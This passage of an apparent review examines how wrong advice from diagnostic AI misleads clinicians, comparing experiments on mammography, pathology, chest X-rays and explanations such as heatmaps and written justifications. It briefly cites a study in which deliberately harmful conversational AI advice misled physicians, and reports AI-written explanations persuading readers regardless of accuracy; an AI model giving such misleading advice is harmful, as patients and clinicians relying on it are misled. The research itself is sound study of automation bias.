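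Without a baseline, the experiment also cannot show whether wrong suggestions reduced accuracy more for inexperienced readers than for very experienced ones. If the very experienced readers would have got 80% right alone, they lost about 35 points, which is more than the 30 that inexperienced readers lose in the first case. The experiment does show that both groups did far worse with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, and that inexperienced readers ended up with the lowest accuracy.

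In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) invented 15 breast-imaging cases, described in text without images. They wrote two versions of each case, one with an accurate estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate, so that differences between cases would not be mistaken for effects of the advice. Each of the 20 radiology residents saw only one version of each case, and half of all the estimates were misleading.

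Residents in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases with accurate estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. For cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. Misleading estimates made almost no difference to residents in their fourth or fifth year, who scored 90.7% overall with accurate estimates and 89.3% with misleading ones.

The AI probably contributed to the early-stage residents' 92%. Even with accurate estimates, they put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group, so they may have recommended biopsies partly because the AI reported a high risk. When residents picked the right group despite a misleading estimate, they still followed the AI and chose the wrong management in 19.4% of cases.

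An earlier experiment shows how figures can mislead without a control group. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians 16 written cases, with two minutes to propose up to three diagnoses for each. Half the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which lacked the right one in eight of the cases. In those eight cases, 56% of the diagnoses these physicians proposed were on the list. This figure overstates how much they copied, because physicians who had not seen the list proposed many of the same diagnoses, and the difference between the groups was only about 15 percentage points.

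### Outcomes that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians stop following bad advice after seeing its results, using a fictitious disease and drug. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label.

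Physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

This mistake is partly understandable, because following the AI's labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because fewer of the others got the drug. A physician who compared recovery rates without accounting for treatment would conclude that the AI was right.

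That cannot explain the results of the second experiment, in which 118 other physicians tested a drug that did nothing. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so recoveries were equally common under both labels. Physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others, when the correct answer was zero. The AI probably did not cause all of this overestimate, because people often credit an ineffective treatment when most patients recover anyway. The 20-point difference between the labels is better evidence of the AI's influence.

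These experiments concern treatment, and the physicians had no patient histories or knowledge of the disease to check the labels against. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable in these conditions. But the physicians saw every outcome immediately, while a radiologist who misses a cancer may not hear about it for years, if at all. Learning from the AI's mistakes is therefore probably harder in practice.

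### The comparisons side by side

Seven of these eleven studies had an unaided baseline.

| Study | Participants and task | Wrong advice | Unaided baseline? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | Mammogram readers | Incorrect prompts | Yes | Readers missed cancers that they had read correctly unaided |
| Povyakalo and colleagues, 2013 | Mammogram readers | Effect of the software overall | Yes | Sensitivity up 1.6 points in the weakest readers, down 14.5 in the six best |
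| Tschandl and colleagues | 155 raters, skin lesions | Planted by swapping probabilities | Yes | Median loss of 6.3% |
| Harada and colleagues | 22 physicians, 16 written cases | 8 of 16 | Yes, a separate group | About 15 points more diagnoses matched the AI's wrong list |
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians, 8 chest X-rays | 2 of 8 | No | Accuracy about 40% (radiologists) and 38% (others) better with accurate advice |
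| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, 40 mammograms after training | 12 of 40 | No | 79.7% against 19.8% (inexperienced), 82.3% against 45.5% (very experienced) |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 8 pathologists, 115 slides | Real errors, including 6 missed cancers that misled readers | Yes | 5 cancer diagnoses lost, but fewer cancers missed overall |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts, 20 images | Real errors, substantial on about half | Yes | Right judgement overturned in 7% of all assessments |
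| Taib and colleagues | 10 readers, 60 mammograms | Real errors in 28 of 60 | Yes | Sensitivity down from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI missed |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 residents, 15 written cases | Half | No | 77.3% against 45.3% (early-stage), 90.7% against 89.3% (advanced) |
| Vinas and colleagues | 105 and 118 physicians, 60 fictitious patients each | Meaningless labels throughout | No | Drug rated about 20 points more effective where the AI predicted it would be |

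The studies with a baseline all found that wrong advice can lead clinicians to wrong answers on cases they would otherwise get right, but they give no single figure for the size of this effect. Sánchez grades the evidence for such harm as a "signal", a category for findings from single studies or from designs open to other explanations. That grade seems fair for the size of the effect, but its existence is harder to doubt because it appears across several specialties and with both planted and real errors.

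### Why the estimates differ

Expertise is the most obvious reason, but its effect seems to depend on the kind of error. Experience often helps when the AI makes an explicit wrong suggestion. The advanced residents were barely affected. Among the pathology experts, reliance on the AI, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience (for example, from 5–10 years to 10–15). Attending physicians, the most senior group in the study by Harada and colleagues, were also less influenced by the AI's list. Most residents and attending physicians in that study said they thought of their own diagnoses before looking at the list, whereas most interns looked at it as soon as they had read the case.

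Experience may help less when the AI overlooks something. The mammogram readers who lost 32 points of sensitivity were highly experienced, and the older software did the most harm to the most skilled readers. In the written breast-imaging cases, by contrast, the text already described the lesion, so residents did not have to find it. This distinction is tentative because none of these experiments used images to test both kinds of error in readers with several levels of experience.

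Experience also doesn't reliably protect clinicians against explicit wrong advice. More than a quarter of the radiologists misdiagnosed every X-ray that came with wrong advice. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) report in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* that deliberately harmful AI advice can also mislead physicians, and that experience offers no clear protection.

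Wrong advice should reduce accuracy most on cases that clinicians usually get right but feel unsure about. On easy cases, nearly all clinicians are right on their own and few follow the wrong advice, while on very hard cases, few would have been right without it. In the dermatology study, when the AI output was normal, raters changed 37.5% of the diagnoses they were unsure of and 14.7% of those they were confident in.

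The X-ray results fit this reasonably well. Physicians' accuracy was high on one case and low on another, whether the advice was right or wrong. They were much more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice on two cases with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where radiologists know findings are easy to miss. An experiment with more cases like these would measure more over-reliance, even with the same physicians.

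The effect of time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Experts followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. They relied on the AI somewhat more when hurried, moving on average 54% of the way towards its estimate instead of 48%. These wrong answers were also further from the truth with the countdown, by 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. But there were only 19 such answers in each condition, and the size of the errors varied widely, so this difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of having many patients waiting.

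The size of the AI's error affects how many people notice it. When pathologists read biopsies, one specialist accepted the AI's diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia for a cancer, which was one category off. Another specialist rejected a diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia for a cancer but still chose high-grade dysplasia. Two less experienced pathologists accepted diagnoses of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. In dermatology, raters switched to the AI's diagnosis more often when the AI gave it a much higher probability than theirs. Clinicians may therefore spot a large error easily if it clashes with the image, but find it persuasive if the AI assigns it a high probability.

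A wrong numerical estimate from the AI can do harm even if the clinician only half believes it. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 30% tumour cells and the AI suggests 10%. Moving halfway towards the AI, as the experts did on average, gives 20%, which is on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. Moving halfway is often sensible when two estimates made in good faith differ, which is partly why it is hard to train people out of it.

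### Rarer errors

In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong. Diagnostic models in routine use should be wrong much less often, and less often still as they improve. None of the experiments varied the error rate while keeping the same wrong cases, so they can't show directly whether clinicians would catch a larger or smaller share of errors if errors were rarer.

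There is a good reason to expect that they would catch a smaller share. Take a radiologist who is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's. If the AI is also right 80% of the time, then when the two disagree each is equally likely to be correct. If the AI is right a times out of 1 and the radiologist r times out of 1, the chance that the AI is correct in a disagreement is

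a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r]

Suppose a radiologist who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The AI will be right in about 83% of these disagreements if its overall accuracy is 95%, and in about 96% if its accuracy is 99%. A radiologist who can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones would therefore do best to defer in nearly every disagreement, and would catch almost none of its mistakes. Skitka's flight simulation is consistent with this, since students with an automated aid missed more of the rare events it failed to announce than students without one.

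The number of patients harmed could still fall as models become more accurate, because far fewer patients would face a model error, even though each error would be more dangerous for the patient concerned. Suppose the radiologist gives up 40% of right answers when a model with 80% accuracy contradicts them, 70% with a 95% model and 90% with a 99% model. In 1,000 scans, the 80% model would be wrong on 160 that the radiologist initially got right, and the radiologist would give up 64 of those right answers. They would give up 28 of 40 with the 95% model and about 7 of 8 with the 99% model.

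This depends on which errors remain. If better models fail mainly on cases that clinicians also get wrong, following their advice will replace few correct diagnoses with wrong ones. If they make odd errors that a person could easily see, clinicians who have stopped looking closely might give up many correct diagnoses. Of the six misread cancer slides, pathologists working without the AI had found the cancer at least sometimes in four and had missed it in the other two.

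Making errors common does not guarantee that clinicians will notice them. Early-stage residents did much worse when given misleading estimates, even though half of all estimates were misleading, and the physicians testing the fictitious drug had 60 chances to learn that the labels meant nothing. When errors are much rarer, clinicians will probably catch a smaller share of them. Measuring this directly would take a far longer experiment than any of these, since a reader would have to view about 1,000 scans to see ten errors from a model that is right 99% of the time.

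## Heatmaps and other visual explanations

Most of those experiments gave explanations to all participants or to none, so they can't show how much an explanation added to the effect of the AI's answer.

### Models that used the wrong evidence

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a trial published in JAMA in December 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues measured this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians were given nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly fail to supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each case, which included a chest X-ray, they rated how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

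Two of the cases had no AI input and served as the trial's baseline, according to Physician's Weekly. Six included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and the ninth included advice from an imaginary colleague. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw heatmaps beside the predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone.

Each biased model followed a crude rule. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, another rated heart failure as likely in anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third rated COPD as likely whenever the researchers had blurred the X-ray. The heatmaps highlighted whatever the rule depended on. Michigan Medicine's press release, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor who saw a prediction of pneumonia next to a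 red patch over bone had good reason to reject it.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in about 73% of their judgements. The table shows how far accuracy rose or fell from there.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (the table's rounded figures give 2.2). The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points).

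The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and even at the top of the confidence interval, the heatmaps would have recovered less than two-thirds of that loss. The trial is therefore good evidence that heatmaps like these do not make a badly biased model safe. It is also evidence against heatmaps making clinicians much more willing to accept wrong predictions, because that would have lowered accuracy by more than three points, the largest drop within the interval. The trial was too small to distinguish no benefit from a modest but worthwhile one, such as recovering five of the 11 points.

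The heatmaps were faithful to what the models had used and looked implausible, which should have helped clinicians spot errors. Clinicians would presumably have caught fewer if the heatmaps had covered a believable part of the lung, as in the example of the rib. However, the participants were not radiologists. Some may not have known what the colours meant, or may have paid more attention to symptoms and blood tests than to the X-ray. The trial doesn't show whether specialists, or clinicians with some training in heatmaps, would have noticed more errors. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that clinicians need better tools that explain why a model reached its decision in a way they can understand.

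Summaries of the trial sometimes mix its two groups. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) compares a gain of 4.4% with a loss of 11.3%, but the gain comes from clinicians who saw heatmaps and the loss from clinicians who did not. A hospital that doesn't know whether its model is sound needs to compare the gain and loss within the same group. If p is the chance that it has the standard model, predictions alone raise accuracy on average only when 2.9p is greater than 11.3(1 − p), so p must exceed 80%. With heatmaps the threshold falls to 67%. That would be a real advantage, but it depends on two small differences (1.5 and 2.3 points), and the larger could easily be due to chance.

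### Errors that a heatmap cannot show

A heatmap shows where a model found something, but not whether the model graded it correctly. This makes heatmaps less useful in mammography, where a common mistake is to put a real finding in the wrong category.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to each read 15 mammograms and give each breast a BI-RADS category, for a total of 2,760 decisions. The researchers chose a suggested category for each breast and told participants that the suggestions came from a real AI. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

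In the first of two studies, one group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart. The bar chart indicated how much features such as the patient's age or the shape and margin of a mass had contributed to the suggestion. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand and set the length of the bars.

Across both studies, the radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the three explanation groups. Like the similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, these studies did not test radiologists without suggestions, so the 50-point gap does not isolate the harm done by wrong suggestions.

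Radiologists had to click to see the suggestion, the heatmap or the bar chart, and the software recorded every click. They opened the suggestion for 84% of the mammograms. Where a heatmap was available, they opened it 83% of the time, usually before the suggestion, and kept it open for about 13% of the reading time, or roughly ten seconds. Lack of use therefore doesn't explain why the heatmaps failed. Radiologists opened the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so it had little opportunity to influence them, and the group with the "full" explanation mostly saw the same things as the group with the heatmap alone.

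The readings without AI can't be used as a baseline because radiologists chose when to click on the AI's suggestion. They were right 61% of the time when they left it closed and 65% when they opened it. The correct decisions they made without opening it were mainly on breasts that were plainly normal or plainly abnormal.

The way the researchers made the heatmaps probably explains some of the result. The senior radiologist coloured the area most likely to be abnormal, while most of the planted errors moved the suggestion by a single category. A correctly placed patch looks the same beside BI-RADS 3 as beside BI-RADS 4, so readers cannot use it to tell which suggestion is correct. A heatmap from a real model might have highlighted an obviously irrelevant area and revealed the error, but it might also have drawn readers away from the lesion.

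The experiment's groups were also small. Its 92 radiologists were split into seven groups, three in the first study and four in the second, with about 13 people each on average. Comparisons between groups of that size could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The participants read the images on their own screens, and more than half normally read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

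The second study tested whether changing participants' attitudes toward AI would reduce their errors. All four groups had the heatmaps and bar charts. Before they started, one group watched a video of experts describing the strengths of medical AI, one watched a video about its weaknesses, one heard both sides, and one saw no video. Again, errors did not differ significantly between the groups. This is not very surprising, because a radiologist who has been warned that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know which of the next 30 suggestions is wrong. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment, radiologists who thought less of AI advice were also misled by it.

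Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues looked for subtler effects in how radiologists reached their decisions. In one type of error, a radiologist opened a correct suggestion and then chose a lower category. Radiologists who had not seen the positive video made 96% of these errors, but they made up six of the seven groups and would have made about 86% even if the video had no effect. The time radiologists spent may matter more. When they resisted a wrong suggestion and got the category right, they spent an average of 89 seconds on the mammogram, compared with 79 seconds overall. It's unclear whether the extra time helped them find the error or they slowed down because they had already noticed something odd.

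### Following good advice and bad

Schoeffer and colleagues pointed out that an explanation can raise accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more often. This seems to explain part of the accuracy gains in the most favourable experiments on visual explanations.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 223 physicians on eight chest X-rays, each with a correct suggested diagnosis. Half of the X-rays each physician saw also had arrows pointing to the abnormality. The arrows raised the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.66%. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they did well without the arrows. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

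Non-specialists often read X-rays at night or in small hospitals where no radiologist is available, so a gain of this size would be useful. But the physicians gave their diagnosis by saying whether they agreed with the advice, and the researchers counted agreement as correct, so a physician who agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The experiment can't show whether the arrows helped physicians see the abnormality for themselves or only made the advice look more authoritative. Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would have failed to dismiss wrong advice, as physicians did in their earlier study with the same X-rays.

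In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave physicians advice from a simulated AI, some of it wrong. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with this advice. Some saw local explanations, which highlight the part of the patient's X-ray that mattered most. Others saw global explanations, which here meant similar images from earlier cases.

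When the AI's advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate when shown highlighted regions and 85.3% accurate when shown similar cases, according to RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the study. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with highlighted regions and 26.1% with similar cases. Physicians also judged the AI's advice more quickly when they saw highlighted regions, whether it was right or wrong.

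Physicians therefore scored 7.5 points higher with highlights than with the other type of explanation when the advice was good, and 2.5 points lower when it was bad. The 2.5-point difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that highlighting the evidence helped physicians see that it was poor. The study compared only two kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether either was better than none. Prinster and colleagues add that the type of explanation affected physicians who weren't aware of any effect, so surveys that ask clinicians which explanations help them may be unreliable.

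The best evidence for heatmaps comes from two randomised experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. In the other, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them faulty. In both experiments, everyone saw a score from a real AI model, and half also saw a heatmap.

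The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on abnormal ones, from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists and from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers. Speed did not change significantly in either group. When the AI's predictions were wrong, however, the two groups' results changed in opposite directions.

| | Score alone | Score with heatmap |
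|---|---|---|
| Radiologists followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Factory workers followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The factory workers became better at telling good predictions from bad, as Senoner and colleagues had expected. The radiologists followed the AI more often whether its predictions were good or bad. They identified 90.4% of the images with lesions whether or not they saw heatmaps, so they improved only by raising fewer false alarms.

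From the model's published accuracy one can work out that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays: it missed two lesions and raised three false alarms. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' accuracy by 9.7 points on the other 45 images and lowered it by 6.9 points on these five. The net effect on the share of images they got right was

0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 8.0 points

By the same arithmetic, the heatmaps would do more good than harm if the model was right on more than 6.9/(9.7 + 6.9), or about 42%, of the images. Most diagnostic models are well above that threshold. This supports heatmaps as a way to get people to follow a good model more often, but not as a protection against its errors. The fall of 6.9 points is also uncertain because it depends on just five X-rays, and a different five might have shown no fall.

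The setting probably explains why the factory workers did better. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board beside the one being inspected. When the heatmap marked a component, the worker could compare the two pictures and see at once whether anything was missing, much as participants in the maze experiments could see a line crossing a wall. The heatmaps were also designed to mark differences from a faultless product. Radiologists have no picture of the same patient's lungs without disease, unless the patient has had an earlier X-ray, so they still have to judge whether a red patch on the heatmap shows disease.

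Senoner and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found a gain of only 1.5 points from explanations, which matches the difference that heatmaps made to the standard model in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. They suggest that seeing biased explanations in the same session lowered participants' trust in the good ones. If this plausible account is right, experiments with many planted errors may understate how much heatmaps help when a model is usually right, and perhaps also how strongly they mislead when it is occasionally wrong.

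### Separating the explanation from the answer

Clinicians usually see an explanation together with the AI's answer, or after it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed the heatmap before the AI's answer. Their participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and, in Britain, sometimes report on them. Each looked for abnormalities in three examinations of the arm or hand, drawn from a set of 21. They answered unaided, then saw a heatmap and answered again, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence.

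The model had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

| | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap alone did not improve accuracy where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, mostly after participants saw the heatmap but before they saw the wrong diagnosis, although this fall was not statistically significant. The heatmap did significantly reduce accuracy on examinations that contained an abnormality, by about eight points according to the study's text and about four according to its main table. The attention account predicts this reduction if the red patch often lay away from the fracture, but the researchers did not record where participants looked.

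Students said the heatmap had changed their mind in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, the heatmap and diagnosis together lowered students' scores by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' scores by 4.3.

The figures call for some caution. Unaided accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, and 43% of the participants used a phone, on which a fine fracture is hard to see. Participants also gave their unaided and heatmap answers for each image separately, but answered for the whole examination after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The improvement at that last stage may therefore come partly from having seen all the views. This problem does not affect the comparison between the unaided and heatmap answers, which concerned the same image.

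In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested their tool, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the factors that most influenced each dose, such as the previous day's blood glucose. They kept the tool's advice but replaced its explanations with nonsense. The study concerns treatment rather than diagnosis, and its explanations are ranked lists rather than heatmaps, but its design shows whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence, which the imaging studies leave open.

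In the main experiment, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their average error, compared with the doses chosen by an expert panel, was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The last improvement was not significant, but their confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of ten.

For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the list without telling the clinicians, so that each factor appeared with another factor's influence. Experts checked that the result made no medical sense. The benefit the clinicians had gained from real explanations shrank and in some cases turned into harm, most of all among those with one to three years' experience. This shows that the content of the explanations influenced the clinicians.

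He and colleagues used a score that combines accuracy with confidence, so one cannot tell how large the harm was in terms of patients' doses. A clinician who becomes less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation is behaving sensibly. Only eight people took part, and they always saw the AI's dose before the explanation. The experiment paired normal advice with bad reasons and did not test the opposite, while the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues saw bad advice with an accurate picture of the bad reasons behind it. Still, the experiment shows that a poor explanation can lead a clinician to abandon a good recommendation, a harm that studies of wrong advice overlook.

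### What the reviews pooled

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference to this result.

An average over all cases can hide two opposite effects, so an average near zero does not show that explanations do nothing, though it is often read that way. When the radiologists saw heatmaps, they gained 9.7 points on correct predictions and lost 6.9 on wrong ones. If their model had been right on 42% of the images, the gain and the loss would have cancelled out, and the effect in a meta-analysis would have been zero. To learn whether explanations reduce over-reliance, researchers have to pool the results for wrong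 advice separately.

Very few medical imaging studies have tested whether explanations affect clinicians' acceptance of wrong predictions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six explicitly tested for this effect, and another five addressed it indirectly.

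| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the research tests whether clinicians like explanations, trust them or perform better with them on average, and the results are mostly favourable. The results on safety are evenly divided. The count of six may be too high, because the review also included studies that compared different amounts of explanation without necessarily separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

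The six studies are also weak individually. Both positive results come from Cabitza and colleagues, who redesigned how the AI gives advice rather than just adding a heatmap. One of the negative results comes from Bergomi and colleagues, whose ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time. The review describes this figure once as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases and once as compliance across all types of explanation. If the second description is right, much of the 86% may be agreement with correct predictions. The other negative result, from Rezaeian and colleagues, is stronger. They had 28 clinicians assess breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, and accuracy was lower with the detailed versions than with the simplest AI display.

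The studies differed too much in their images, explanations and measures for a meta-analysis. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% at high risk of bias. In one of the better studies, by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made after seeing it were for the worse. The heatmaps changed decisions, but the good and bad changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

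Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples, such as similar cases, or altered images that show what would have changed the AI's answer. They argue that examples make clinicians compare alternatives, while a heatmap only requires them to look. This hypothesis is reasonable, but there is little evidence that it holds when the AI's advice is wrong. The most rigorous study they cite measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 participants who were not medical experts. In the chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, physicians who saw similar cases still got about three-quarters of diagnoses wrong when the AI's advice was wrong.

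## Written explanations compared with heatmaps

A written explanation can name the sign that supports a diagnosis, whereas a heatmap leaves the reader to work out what the sign is. Naming the sign might make a mistake easier to catch, or it might only make the mistake more convincing. Two large experiments compared these formats and reported results separately for right and wrong advice.

### Accurate and inaccurate explanations of chest X-rays

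Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 doctors and medical students, most of them from Britain and Romania. They had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's answer alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, and with both. The experiment had no condition without the AI to serve as a baseline.

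For each X-ray, the AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant chose "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI was right on 70% of the cases in every condition. Participants believed they were using four different AIs, but the same image classifier produced all the answers. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. The written explanations came from a language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports. This component started from the classifier's answer, so when the classifier wrongly answered "pneumonia", it wrote a justification for pneumonia.

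Three radiologists judged whether each answer was right and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Clinical correctness differs from faithfulness and plausibility, and it doesn't always match the correctness of the diagnosis. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a white patch at the base of the lung but wrongly give pneumonia as the cause. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, which gives four kinds of case when combined with whether the answer was right.

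| | Less accurate explanation | More accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |

They give an example of each:

- **Revealing:** The AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue. Its explanations were poor, and participants who saw them caught the error more often than those who saw only the answer.
- **Misleading:** The AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage, bleeding into the air sacs. The radiologists rated its explanations highly, and these led participants to accept the mistake.
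- **Confusing:** The AI correctly identified aspiration, in which food or fluid enters the lungs, but poor explanations made participants less accurate than the answer alone did.
- **Convincing:** The AI correctly identified pneumonia and explained it well. Accuracy was high, especially with the written explanation.

### Text that works whether or not it is accurate

Across all 80 cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined.

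Written explanations were particularly harmful in the misleading cases, where participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong answer than when they saw no explanation. For wrong advice, this is the only significant difference that Kayser and colleagues report between written explanations and the answer alone. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the two sets of X-rays were not quite the same. An answer without an explanation has no accuracy rating, so they classified those cases by the average rating of the explanations shown in the other conditions. The experiment therefore supports the claim that written explanations are worse than heatmaps more strongly than the claim that they are worse than no explanation.

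The same tendency helped in the confusing cases, where the AI was right but its explanation was poor. Participants did 6.6 points better in these cases with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 5.7 points better than with text and a heatmap together. As the persuasion account predicts, they seem to have followed the AI more readily when its explanation was written, and to have paid little attention to whether the explanation was correct.

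With heatmaps, by contrast, participants responded to the map's accuracy, which helped when an accurate map accompanied a right answer or a poor map accompanied a wrong one. In the misleading and confusing cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with the answer alone. In the revealing and convincing cases, accuracy was highest with text and heatmap together, exceeding the answer alone by 6.3 points according to one passage of the paper and 4.3 according to another. That benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other effects did not.

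The benefit in ordinary use would depend on how often the explanation's accuracy matches the answer's. The two usually matched in the AI's raw output, where wrong answers tended to come with much less accurate explanations. But the researchers chose their 80 cases from a pool of 160 to spread the explanation ratings as evenly as possible. Misleading and confusing cases were therefore probably more common in the experiment than in a clinic, so the experiment may understate what a heatmap adds.

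It is unclear why adding a heatmap to the text reduced over-reliance. The text was the same in both conditions, and participants spent about as long on each case (42.8 seconds with text alone, 43.1 with both). The heatmap may have helped them check the text. For example, someone told about "an opacity in the left lower lobe" would have reason to doubt it if the heatmap highlighted the right lung. Alternatively, the heatmap may have made the AI look less competent. On average, participants guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. But they liked the combined display almost as much as text alone, which counts somewhat against this second explanation.

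Participants ranked the four displays from 1 (best) to 4. Text had an average rank of 1.85, text with a heatmap 2.05, the answer with no explanation 2.98 and a heatmap alone 3.11. Slightly more people ranked the combined display first than text (40.0% against 38.9%), but the general preference for text is clear. Participants also accepted more mistakes with text than with either display that included a heatmap, so a hospital that chose software by doctors' preferences could easily choose a riskier display.

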